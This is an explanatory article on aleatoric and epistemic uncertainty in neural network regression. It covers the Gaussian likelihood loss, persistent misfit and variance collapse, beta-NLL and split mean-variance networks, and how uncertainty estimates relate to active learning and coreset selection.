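# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural network regression, and their use in selecting training data

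## Two kinds of uncertainty in a regression prediction

Regression means predicting a number from a set of inputs, such as the strength of a concrete sample from its age and ingredients. A neural network learns from examples that each pair an input x with a measured target y, then predicts y for new inputs. Its predictions can be wrong for two reasons. Targets may differ between cases with identical inputs, so no single prediction can match them all. The network may also have learned the wrong relation between input and target, because it had too few examples or because training smoothed away real structure. Researchers call uncertainty from varying targets *aleatoric*, after the Latin word for dice, and uncertainty about the relation *epistemic*, after the Greek word for knowledge.

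*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

### How the squared error divides

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, write each target in the usual way as

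y = f(x) + ε,

where f is a fixed but unknown function and ε is random noise, taken here to have mean zero and variance σ²(x). If the variance is the same at every input, the noise is homoscedastic. If it changes with the input, the noise is heteroscedastic.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give an artificial example in which the two difficulties occur in different places. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, the function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the function goes through more than seven full cycles, while the noise variance stays under 0.03. Above 0.4, the function slopes gently down and the noise variance rises towards 1. A network trained on a modest number of examples should therefore have most of its epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and most of its aleatoric uncertainty above it.

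To put numbers on the two kinds, fix one input x and imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh sample of examples and with a fresh random seed (the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples). Each run gives its own prediction ŷ(x). Let m(x) be the average of these predictions. The gap between a new target and the prediction from one run is then a sum of three parts:

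y − ŷ(x) = ε + (f(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − ŷ(x)).

Now square both sides and average over the new noise and over the training runs. The cross-products vanish. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the training run, and m(x) − ŷ(x) has mean zero by the definition of m(x), while f(x) − m(x) is a constant. That leaves

E[(y − ŷ(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))² + Var(ŷ(x)).

The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared misfit and the variance over training runs. *Misfit*, which statisticians call bias, is the gap between the true function and the average prediction. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive the same split but average only over datasets. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman also average over the random seed, because two networks trained on identical data can still make different predictions.

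Suppose f(x) = 3 at some input and the noise variance there is 0.25. Over many runs the network predicts 2.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50. A perfect predictor would still have an error of 0.25, and the other 0.25 is the *reducible error*, which some papers call regret.

Aleatoric uncertainty at x is the noise variance σ²(x). Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f(x), measured as the squared misfit plus the variance over training runs. Gruber and colleagues likewise define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the target given the inputs, and everything else as epistemic. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) matches epistemic uncertainty with the variance term alone, but notes that other assignments are possible. The wider definition seems better, because a network that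 gives the same wrong answer after every training run has zero variance, yet its users still don't know f.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that a very flexible learner, such as a neural network, can represent the best predictor almost exactly, so error from a badly chosen class of functions essentially disappears. Jiménez and colleagues agree about the class of functions but argue that the trained network can still misfit. Because data are finite, training requires regularisation (techniques that hold a network to simpler functions than the training data alone would suggest), which pulls the average prediction away from f even when the network could represent f perfectly.

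The two kinds of uncertainty are also less independent than the formula may suggest. Where targets are noisier, the function is usually harder to estimate too, other things being equal. For example, if a model averages n measurements made at one input, its misfit is zero and its variance over training runs is σ²/n, so its expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n. More measurements shrink only the second term, but doubling the noise variance doubles both. Similarly, in the prediction interval that Gruber and colleagues give for linear regression, the uncertainty about the fitted line scales with the noise.

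### True quantities and estimates

All three terms in the decomposition are properties of the data source and the training procedure. Someone with one dataset and one trained network cannot observe any of them separately, only the *residual*, the difference between a measured target and the prediction, which is the sum of the noise and the network's own error.

She can, however, estimate them. Some networks output a predicted noise variance next to the predicted value. An *ensemble*, meaning several networks trained on the same task, adds an epistemic estimate, because its members disagree more on some inputs than on others. The usual method averages the members' noise variances to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, takes the variance of their predicted values to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and adds the two to get the *total uncertainty*. Jiménez and colleagues label both parts "estimate"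 in their formula, which is apt because the method doesn't guarantee that either number is close to the quantity it is named after.

Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a held-out set of real targets tests only the total uncertainty, so an aleatoric estimate that is too large can make up for an epistemic estimate that is too small. Even the total can appear correct on average when it is wrong at individual inputs. In one of their examples, the noise varies with the input, but the model assumes a constant noise level of the right average size. Its 68% prediction intervals are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, yet they contain 65% of the observations. They propose using simulated data, where the experimenter chose f and σ² and can compare each estimate with the truth. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) also argues for comparison with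 the true noise level, and observes that other work often reports prediction error instead.

In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) estimated both kinds of uncertainty in classification, where the target is a category rather than a number. They compared ensembles of text classifiers trained on reduced and on larger versions of six datasets. With more training examples, the epistemic estimate fell, as one would hope, on all six datasets for the larger of two ensemble sizes and on five of six for the smaller. The aleatoric estimate rose on some datasets and fell on others, and on average it rose. Extra training examples cannot change the true noise, so where the aleatoric estimate changed, at least one of the two values was wrong. Heiss and colleagues describe the estimates as noisy and hard to compare across datasets.

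### Noise is relative to the inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty, often called "irreducible", is irreducible only for a fixed set of input variables. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x₁, and x₂ is not recorded. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁, which is always off by exactly 1. The noise variance is therefore 1, and collecting more pairs of x₁ and y would not reduce it. If x₂ is also recorded, the two inputs determine y exactly and the noise variance is 0, even though the process that produces y has not changed.

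Gruber and colleagues give the general rule. If z stands for whatever is unrecorded, then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + Var(E[y | x, z]),

with the outer average and variance taken over the values z can have at that x. The noise without z is the average noise that would remain with z, plus the spread in the best prediction that z would have explained. In the example this is 0 + 1. The spread cannot be negative, so recording another feature never raises the noise on average.

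Adding an input feature can raise aleatoric uncertainty in particular cases. Heiss and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts whether a home will sell, given its price and floor area. A flat of 1,000 square feet at 10 million dollars looks almost certain not to sell. Adding the information that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the chance of a sale close to one half, where uncertainty is highest.

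Adding features also increases epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a function of more inputs is harder to fit and so needs more data. A network given both x₁ and x₂ has to learn how y depends on two variables instead of one from the same number of examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty have a definite meaning only relative to a setting, which includes the choice of inputs. Some authors prefer to call uncertainty epistemic whenever a further feature could remove it, and some critics doubt that the distinction is coherent. The decomposition above is unambiguous, though, when the inputs are fixed in advance.

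Large epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more examples, and large aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to measure more features or to measure the target more accurately. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for classification. For each new case, the method computes a set of plausible classes and accepts the prediction if only one class is left. Otherwise, it compares the two uncertainty estimates. If the epistemic estimate is at least as large as the aleatoric one, the method obtains the label of another, similar example and retrains. If the aleatoric estimate is larger, it measures a further kind of data on the case at hand. In a hospital dataset, the kinds of data are the patient's online medical record, laboratory tests and microbiological cultures. The comparison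 assumes that the two estimates are on the same scale, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default. It also requires each estimate to be roughly right, and the drift in the text classifiers is a reason for caution about that.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what counts as an example. In the hospital time series that Heiss and colleagues mention, more frequent measurements reduce aleatoric uncertainty if each patient is one example, because the measurements are then extra features. They reduce epistemic uncertainty if each measurement is an example.

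### Two ways of selecting data

When more examples are needed, the targets are often much harder to obtain than the inputs. A chemist can list thousands of candidate molecules in an afternoon but may need days to measure a property of one. *Active learning* uses the current model to help choose which targets to obtain. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026) describes the common form, which starts with a small labelled set and a large *pool* of unlabelled inputs. One trains a model, picks the most informative input from the pool, obtains its label from a human expert or some other source, adds the pair to the training set and retrains. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out or the model is good enough.

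The *acquisition score* is a number that measures how informative each input is, so that a computer can rank the pool. *Reciprocal Learning* (2024) lists uncertainty, representativeness and expected change in the model as possible criteria. The score could be an estimate of epistemic uncertainty or of total uncertainty, which includes the noise. The natural comparison is the *random baseline*, which uses the same training procedure and the same number of labels but draws inputs from the pool at random. Without this baseline, an improvement during labelling shows only that more data help.

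Choosing which labelled examples to keep, or how heavily to weight each one, is a different task from active learning. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) distinguishes coreset selection, which keeps a subset of an already labelled dataset, from the closely related task of active learning, which picks a batch from an unlabelled pool and sends it for annotation. Keeping fewer labelled examples can save training time, but it doesn't save money on labels, which have already been paid for.

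The two tasks also differ in the information available for the score. For a labelled example, a selection rule can use the residual, which is the model's actual error. A pool input has no target yet, so the rule has to rely on the input and the model's own estimates, which may be wrong. But a large residual may mean either that the network has not learned the function near that input or only that the target was noisy.

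Some methods belong to both settings. *Zero-Shot Coreset Selection via Iterative Subspace Sampling* (2024) picks a subset before any data is labelled, which reduces both labelling and training. Discarding 90% of ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, in this way avoids 1.15 million labels. The mathematics also overlaps. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* (2022) shows that many scores from both settings approximate the same few measures of information. Even so, success in pruning labelled data is weak evidence that a method will work for choosing what to label from a pool, because the pruning rule may have used targets that are unavailable before labelling.

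A regression network's uncertainty estimates need two checks. The first is whether the predicted noise variance is close to σ²(x) and the disagreement within an ensemble is close to the reducible error. The second is whether choosing inputs by these estimates gives a more accurate network than the random baseline does with the same number of labels.

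## Learning the noise level from the data

A *mean-variance network* estimates the noise variance from the measured targets. For each input x, it outputs a mean μ(x), which serves as the prediction, and an estimate v(x) of the true noise variance σ²(x). David Nix and Andreas Weigend trained such networks in 1994, and most later methods are variations on theirs.

### The Gaussian likelihood loss

Training treats each target as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance v(x). The probability density of a target y is then

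p(y | x) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2v)) / √(2πv).

Good values of μ and v make the observed targets probable, so training minimises the negative logarithm of this density. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the term that contains only 2π is a constant, which leaves

L = (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v.

This is the *Gaussian likelihood loss*, which many papers call the NLL (negative log-likelihood). Training minimizes its average over all examples. If v were the same for every example, only the squared error would vary, and the method would reduce to ordinary least squares.

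Gradient descent changes the network's weights so that each output moves against its gradient. The two gradients are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²).

The gradient for v is positive when v is larger than the squared residual and negative when v is smaller, so descent moves v towards the squared residual. Suppose the dataset contains several targets for one input and the mean is fixed. The gradient averaged over those targets is zero only when v equals the average squared residual, where the loss is lowest. For example, with targets 2, 3 and 4 and a predicted mean of 3, the squared residuals are 1, 0 and 1, so the best v is 2/3. This calculation uses only the targets and the predicted mean, so the method needs no "uncertainty labels", as Kendall and Gal (2017) note in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*.

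Most datasets have only one target per input, so the network has to pool residuals from similar inputs. This works only if v(x) cannot change too quickly from one input to the next. A network's raw output can also be negative, which would make it invalid as a variance. Kendall and Gal therefore have the network output log v, which can be any real number. Using log v also avoids division by zero.

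For a fixed mean, the expected squared residual of a new target at x is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

The best v(x) is therefore the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so it overestimates the noise wherever the predicted mean is wrong.

### Loss attenuation

The gradient for μ is the residual divided by v, so a point with a high predicted variance affects the mean less. Kendall and Gal call this *learned loss attenuation*. The network cannot lower its loss simply by predicting a huge variance everywhere, because ½ log v grows with v, and a tiny variance inflates the first term where residuals are large. Kendall and Gal argue that the attenuation makes training more robust to wrong labels. They tested it on a regression task, estimating the distance of each pixel in an image, and a classification task, assigning each pixel to a category. They report improvements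 of 1–3% over baselines without uncertainty estimates, which they attribute to the reduced effect of noisy data.

If the predicted variances are correct, this weighting is what a statistician would choose. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with noise variance 0.01 and the other with noise variance 1. The most precise weighted average gives the first measurement 100 times the weight of the second and has a variance of about 0.0099. A plain average has a variance of about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.01 from using the first instrument alone.

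### How a misfit persists

The same weighting does harm when v is high because the predicted mean is wrong. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 everywhere. In region A, the network has learned the function, so the best v is 0.01. In region B, its predictions are off by 1, so the best v is 0.01 + 1² = 1.01. Dividing by v gives each point in A a weight of 100 and each point in B a weight of about 0.99, so the points with the large error count about a hundredth as much as the points the network already predicts well.

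Suppose A and B hold equally many points, and a change to the network's weights would reduce the error in B from 1 to 0.9 but push the predictions in A off by 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss falls by 0.095 in B and rises by 0.005 in A, so the change reduces the overall loss. With the Gaussian likelihood loss and the current variances, the average loss falls by 0.094 in B but rises by 0.5 in A. Gradient descent therefore doesn't make the change, and the misfit in B persists.

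If the network learned the function in B and lowered v there to 0.01, the average loss in B would fall by about 2.3, far more than fitting the small step could save. The good fit therefore minimizes the Gaussian likelihood loss, but gradient descent may not reach it in any reasonable time.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli et al., 2022) describes the process as self-amplifying. Where the network starts to fit the function, the residuals shrink, v shrinks with them, and the weight of those points goes up. Once v matches the squared residual at a point, the gradient for the mean is about 1/|y − μ| in size, so a larger error produces a smaller correction. The paper also shows that the gradient for the mean is proportional to the gradient of the ordinary squared error on a dataset in which each point appears with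 probability proportional to 1/v, so training in effect undersamples the inputs that the network predicts badly.

Their main demonstration uses a function that looks easy to learn:

y = 0.4 sin(2πx) + noise,

with 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 12 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 throughout. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units. Trained on the squared error, it reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. Trained on the Gaussian likelihood loss, it still predicted part of the curve badly after 10 million updates. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. This state is hard to leave, because the errors above and below the line cancel. It then began to fit the curve from the left, and the remaining region lost weight. The effective probability of sampling a point there fell to about 1 in 100,000,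 against 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

A flat prediction of zero would have a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 0.28 on this curve, and the noise alone gives 0.01. When Seitzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random seeds and optimisers, no run got below 0.1. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat, but most settings still failed. Where the prediction stays flat, the best variance estimate v is about 0.08, roughly 800 times the true noise variance of 0.0001.

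Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in ObjectSlide, a simulated task in which an agent slides an object along a line and the network predicts the object's movement. Trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss, the network predicted easy examples very accurately and gave high variances for a group of hard ones. The hard examples were the most important to predict correctly, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

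### Beta-NLL

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, *beta-NLL*, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

L_β = v^β × [(y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v],

where β is between 0 and 1 and training treats the factor v^β as a constant when it computes gradients. Without that condition, v would cancel out of the first term at β = 1, and nothing would tie the predicted variance to the residuals. With it, the gradients become

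∂L_β/∂μ = (μ − y) / v^(1−β)

∂L_β/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v^(2−β)).

At β = 0, this is the original loss. At β = 1, the gradient for the mean does not depend on the predicted variance and is the same as the gradient of the squared error. At β = 0.5, each point's weight in that gradient is one over its predicted standard deviation. In the example with regions A and B, a point in A outweighs a point in B by about 100 to 1 at β = 0 and by about 10 to 1 at β = 0.5, and the two points have equal weight at β = 1.

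The extra factor in beta-NLL only rescales the gradient for v, so the best variance for a fixed mean is the same for every β. Beta-NLL helps the network correct a misfit in the mean, but any misfit that remains still raises the predicted variance.

On the sine curve, β = 0.5 and β = 1 gave good fits over a wide range of settings. On ObjectSlide, the test RMSE was 0.0192 at β = 0 and 0.0064 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.0068 for a network trained on squared error alone. Seitzer and colleagues also compared the losses on 12 standard tabular datasets and counted how often each loss was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

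| Loss | Datasets (of 12) with best or tied RMSE | Datasets (of 12) with best or tied log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood (β = 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Squared error | 12 | no variance estimate |
| Student-t likelihood | 5 | 10 |

Plain squared error had the best or tied-best accuracy on every dataset. Even β = 1 did not quite match it, although the gradient for the mean is the same. This is probably because the mean and variance shared hidden layers, so the variance gradient still changed the features from which the network computed the mean. A loss based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution and allows for error in the variance, usually gave better likelihoods than beta-NLL.

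Beta-NLL adds almost no computation, but it has drawbacks. The closer β is to 1, the more noisy points affect the predicted mean, so the user has to decide whether high-variance points are more likely to be noisy or just hard to fit. Seitzer and colleagues accept that no single value suits every task and suggest starting at 0.5. Beta-NLL can also worsen the likelihood. When they estimated depth from photographs, β = 0.5 improved the RMSE slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5.

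Another drawback is that the loss no longer measures how good the model is, because the factor v^β changes during training. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the original likelihood instead. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, fits means and variances with beta-NLL because it is more stable, but specifies the full Gaussian likelihood for a step where a loss with the same minimum would not be enough.

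### Variance collapse

The Gaussian likelihood loss can also produce a variance that is far too small. Training fits v to the residuals on the training targets, which are smaller than the residuals on new targets because training also fits the mean to the training targets. For example, if a model predicts the average of n measurements made at one input, its expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n on a new measurement, but only σ² − σ²/n on the measurements it averaged. The second value is half the true noise variance σ² when n = 2, and zero when n = 1.

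A large neural network can come close to the case n = 1 at every input, because it has enough parameters to fit all the training targets, noise included. As the residuals go to zero, the gradient for v becomes 1/(2v), which is always positive and grows as v shrinks, so training lowers v at an increasing rate. With a residual of exactly zero, the loss has no minimum. It is −2.3 at v = 0.01, −6.9 at v = 10⁻⁶ and −13.8 at v = 10⁻¹². The loss on new data, however, becomes very large. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the network has memorised one target, the expected squared difference between that target and a second one at the same input is 0.02. With v = 10⁻⁶, the expected loss on the second target is about 10,000.

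Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied this collapse together with its opposite, in which the mean is flat and the variance absorbs everything. They point out that a single perfectly fitted training point is enough to make the loss unstable. Regularising the mean alone is therefore not safe, since even a heavily smoothed curve is likely to pass through some target. They used separate networks for the mean and the precision (one over the variance) and minimised

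ρL + (1 − ρ) [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²],

where θ and φ are the weights of the mean network and the precision network. The number ρ sets how much the data count against the penalties, and γ sets how much of the total penalty falls on the mean.

They trained networks over a grid of values of ρ and γ on simulated data and four tabular datasets. When the penalties dominated, both functions were constant. When most of the penalty fell on the mean, the mean stayed flat and the precision network accounted for the residuals. When the penalties were weak, the mean fitted the training targets almost exactly and the variance nearly vanished. Only a fairly narrow region in between gave a sensible mean and variance, and some of the changes between behaviours were abrupt. The pattern was similar on all the datasets and also appeared in a mathematical model that replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions,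 so the particular architecture is probably not the cause.

They advise searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which crossed the useful region in their experiments. With N candidate values for each setting, this takes about N training runs instead of N². Models chosen this way usually did as well as beta-NLL or better. On the concrete-strength dataset, their mean squared error was 0.11, against 15.0 for beta-NLL, but beta-NLL's standard deviation of 28.8 over six runs suggests that a few failed runs account for most of its average. On a power-plant dataset, beta-NLL was slightly more accurate. The search doesn't guarantee a useful model. On standardised housing data, the chosen models had an error of 1.22, which is worse than the error of about 1 from a constant prediction.

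A longer treatment, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves that the model with smooth functions has no finite solution without regularisation, and that penalising only the mean or only the precision leaves the loss without a lower bound. Its proof that a solution exists with both penalties also assumes an upper limit on the precision, which amounts to a minimum variance. Without this limit, penalties on roughness cannot rule out collapse, because a smooth mean that passes through every target has a finite penalty and a constant precision has none, however large it is. Many implementations include a minimum variance anyway. Seitzer and colleagues, for example, add 10⁻⁸ to every predicted variance.

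### Later evidence on the two failures

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) supports the account of variance collapse more clearly than the account of persistent misfit. The researchers trained modern networks on molecular properties, ages from photographs of faces, and two tabular datasets, and stopped training based on the accuracy of the mean on held-out data rather than the likelihood. Under these conditions, they mostly did not see the poor mean fits that earlier papers had described. For ages, the mean absolute error was 4.86 with the ordinary Gaussian likelihood loss, 4.87 with beta-NLL and 4.88 with a constant variance. The problem may persist slightly for four of the molecular energies, where the ordinary loss gave errors 4–7% higher than a constant variance did.

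Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, before the mean had converged. This could explain part of Seitzer and colleagues' results on ObjectSlide, where they selected models by validation likelihood. It can't explain why their network still had not learned the sine curve after 10 million updates.

Another possible explanation is the size of the misfit relative to the noise. On the sine curve, a flat prediction has a squared error 800 times the noise variance, so badly fitted points lose almost all their weight. If the noise variance is 1 and the mean is off by 1, the best v is 2, and the badly fitted points keep half the weight of the others, which training can recover from. Persistent misfit is therefore a serious risk mainly where the targets are precise and part of the function is hard to learn. It may never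 occur in a dataset with substantial noise everywhere.

Rare examples can raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses regression with few examples at the extremes, such as photographs of very old people in a dataset for estimating age. The paper argues that rare examples have large residuals, so the Gaussian likelihood loss raises their variance instead of correcting their mean. Its method reverses the attenuation by giving a point *more* weight in fitting the mean when its predicted standard deviation is high, especially if its target is rare. Combined with a second component that reorganises the network's features, this gave the best results on two of the three accuracy measures for rare examples, on three benchmarks. The reversal is sensible if high variance means that the network has not yet learned those cases, but if the rare targets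 are actually noisy, it amplifies the noise that Kendall and Gal wanted to suppress.

Jordahn and colleagues agree with the earlier work on variance collapse. Without a correction, their mean-variance networks predicted variances near zero and had extremely poor likelihoods on test data. The networks often still ranked the inputs correctly, with higher variances where errors were larger, so multiplying all the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, corrected most of the problem. Jordahn and colleagues are less convinced that regularisation is the solution. Tuning the penalties often takes too much computation for large models, and very large networks can keep improving on new data after they fit every training target, so a penalty that prevents an exact fit might reduce accuracy.

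Reweighting the loss does not solve this problem. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested beta-NLL with β = 1, and a loss that stops the variance term from changing the mean directly, in networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output. Networks trained with either loss remained overconfident. Beta-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in test log-likelihood to *cross-fitting*, the paper's own method, which computes each residual with a mean model that was not trained on that example. Both losses still fitted the variance to residuals on examples used to train the mean.

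## Split networks that predict the mean and the variance separately

Persistent misfit and variance collapse arise when one training run fits both the mean and the variance to the same targets. A *split network* separates the two fits to some degree.

Researchers use "split" to describe either the architecture or the training. In a split architecture, the mean and the variance have separate hidden layers on top of shared ones, or come from two networks with no weights in common. In split training, updates may alternate between the mean and the variance, the training code may stop the variance gradient from reaching shared weights, or a variance network may be added only after the mean is final. A split architecture doesn't imply split training. If two separate networks minimise one Gaussian likelihood loss, the gradient for the mean network still depends on the variance predicted by the other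 network. "Deep split ensembles" split the input features, not the mean and the variance.

### A hidden layer for the variance

Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which receives the raw inputs and the outputs of the hidden units that compute the mean. Without this layer, the log variance could only be a weighted sum of features the network had learned for predicting the mean, which worked less well in their experience. They thought the mean and the variance should have completely separate hidden units when they depend on the inputs in unrelated ways.

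They also described persistent misfit, 28 years before Seitzer and colleagues. Their solution was to train in three phases:

1. Divide the data at random into halves A and B. Train the mean on A with the squared error, and stop when the error on B is lowest.
2. Freeze the mean. Train the variance layer to predict the squared residuals on B, and use A to decide when to stop.
3. Divide the data into two new halves and unfreeze all the weights. Minimise the Gaussian likelihood loss on one half, and stop when it is lowest on the other.

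Their first test used simulated data with f(x) = sin(3x) sin(5x) and a noise variance between 0.02 and 1.02. They trained on 1,000 examples and evaluated on 100,000. The squared error, divided by the overall variance of the targets, was 0.593 after the first phase. The second phase left it unchanged because the mean was frozen, and the third, joint phase reduced it to 0.570. The true function would have scored 0.563, so the joint phase removed about three quarters of the reducible error. Most of the improvement was at low-noise inputs, and accuracy fell slightly at noisy ones. The variance estimates were also good, with 67.0% of the new targets within one predicted standard deviation of the mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of a normal distribution.

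The second test was to predict the intensity of a laser from its 25 previous values. The known noise is rounding error of at most 0.5, about the same everywhere, but the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 6.9 on the evaluation data. Rounding cannot explain this range, so most of the larger values must reflect errors in the predicted mean. Nix and Weigend describe the variance output as the sum of the noise and the model's own error, and use it to show where the model predicts poorly. The variance output was still too small on new data, where only 88.0% of targets fell within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training data.

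### Two networks with an adjustable loss

Gurevich and Stuke (2018), in *Pairing an arbitrary regressor with an artificial neural network estimating aleatoric uncertainty*, trained two networks at the same time. One predicts the target, and the other outputs a number z that is high where the prediction is reliable. The loss for each example is

ℓ · a(z) + λ · b(z),

where ℓ is the prediction loss (such as the squared error), a is a positive increasing function, b is a decreasing function and λ is a positive constant. A high z makes errors expensive, and a low z incurs a penalty through b. With the squared error, a(z) = z, b(z) = −log z and λ = 1, this is twice the Gaussian likelihood loss, with z = 1/v.

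In the version that they tested most, z lies between 0 and 1, with a(z) = −log(1 − z) and b(z) = −log z. If the average prediction loss near some input is ℓ, the total is lowest when

ℓ = λ(1/z − 1),

so anyone who knows z can calculate the expected loss. For the squared error, this is the variance estimate. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution and works for other losses, such as the absolute error.

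At the best z, the gradient for the first network weights the prediction error by log(1 + λ/ℓ). In the earlier example, regions A and B have average squared errors of 0.01 and 1.01. A point in A outweighs a point in B by nearly 100 to 1 when λ is very small, by about 25 to 1 at λ = 0.1, and by about 3.5 to 1 at λ = 5. The constant λtherefore has much the same effect as β in beta-NLL. Seitzer and colleagues moved the weights towards equality, whereas Gurevich and Stuke recommend small values of λ, which keep them unequal.

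As with β, the best λ depends on whether large errors come from noise or from a poor fit. In one of Gurevich and Stuke's simulations, they came from noise. 80% of the data lay in two narrow strips with strong noise, and the other 20% followed a smooth curve exactly. Outside the strips, the first network fitted the curve well with λ = 0.05. An ordinary network and the paired networks at λ = 2 both fitted it much worse.

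On six tabular datasets, the pairs were about as accurate as two networks trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss. The RMSE was 5.46 against 5.60 for concrete strength, for example, and 4.13 against 4.09 for power-plant output. To test how well the uncertainty estimates rank the test examples, Gurevich and Stuke removed the examples one at a time, most uncertain first, and averaged the RMSE of the remaining ones over all stages of removal. The pairs had a lower average on five of the six datasets (3.80 against 4.00 for concrete) and a clearly higher one on the sixth, yacht resistance (0.41 against 0.25).

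### Alternating updates

In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) alternate between updating the mean network with the variance fixed and updating the variance network with the mean fixed. They do this because a single observation provides no information about the variance if the mean is unknown, since the mean can match the observation exactly. If the mean is known, the squared residual gives at least a rough estimate of the variance.

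The argument has a gap because the mean is still an estimate, even when it is held fixed during an update. The mean network has already adapted to the same targets, so the residuals are still too small. Each update to the mean also still divides the residual by the predicted variance v, so the cause of persistent misfit remains.

Detlefsen and colleagues made three changes besides alternation. They built each training batch from groups of neighbouring inputs, so that the network could estimate the variance in each region from several residuals. They had the network predict a distribution over variances rather than a single value, which makes the predictive distribution a Student's t. They also moved the variance towards a preset value as an input gets further from the training data. When they tested the changes one at a time on four datasets, the groups of neighbouring inputs and the distribution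 over variances raised the test likelihood most.

With all four changes, their model had the best test log-likelihood on 10 of 13 tabular datasets. On the concrete strength dataset, its log-likelihood was −1.78, compared with −4.23 for an ordinary mean-variance network and −3.06 for an ensemble. The neural networks had similar RMSEs on most datasets, so the gain came mainly from better variances. Detlefsen and colleagues also tested the variance estimates on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, which provided enough measurements for each calendar day to calculate its variance without a model. Their method's estimates were closest to these variances. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a statistical model with built-in uncertainty) were nearly as close, while the ordinary mean-variance network's estimates were far too low.

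They say that separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are desirable but less feasible, and that their variance network represents the two together. Far from the training data, for example, the preset value is high because the model has seen nothing similar, whether or not the targets there are noisy.

### Stopped gradients

*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) calls a mean-variance network *faithful* if its predicted mean is at least as accurate, on average, as that of a reduced network. The reduced network omits every part that only serves the variance and is trained on the squared error.

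One way to meet the standard is to train a mean network, freeze it, and then train a separate variance network. Stirn and colleagues argue that the user then has to judge when the mean has converged, and that stopping too early can ruin both estimates. They add that the variance network has to learn its features from scratch, even though both networks would probably learn some of the same ones, such as edge detectors for photographs.

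Their own design has shared layers, called the trunk, which feed a small output network for the mean and another for the variance. Training differs from the Gaussian likelihood method in two ways. It multiplies the gradient for the mean by v, which cancels the division by v and leaves μ − y, exactly as with the squared error. It also stops the variance gradient from changing the trunk. Both changes together amount to minimising

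½(y − μ)² + (y − μ̄)² / (2v) + ½ log v,

where μ̄ equals μ but counts as a constant when the computer calculates gradients, as do the trunk features that feed v. The first term trains the trunk and the mean output, and the other two train only the variance output.

If both networks start from the same weights and use the same random seed, every update to the trunk and the mean output is the same as in the reduced network, so the two make identical predictions. Beta-NLL doesn't guarantee this, even at β = 1, because it doesn't stop the variance gradient.

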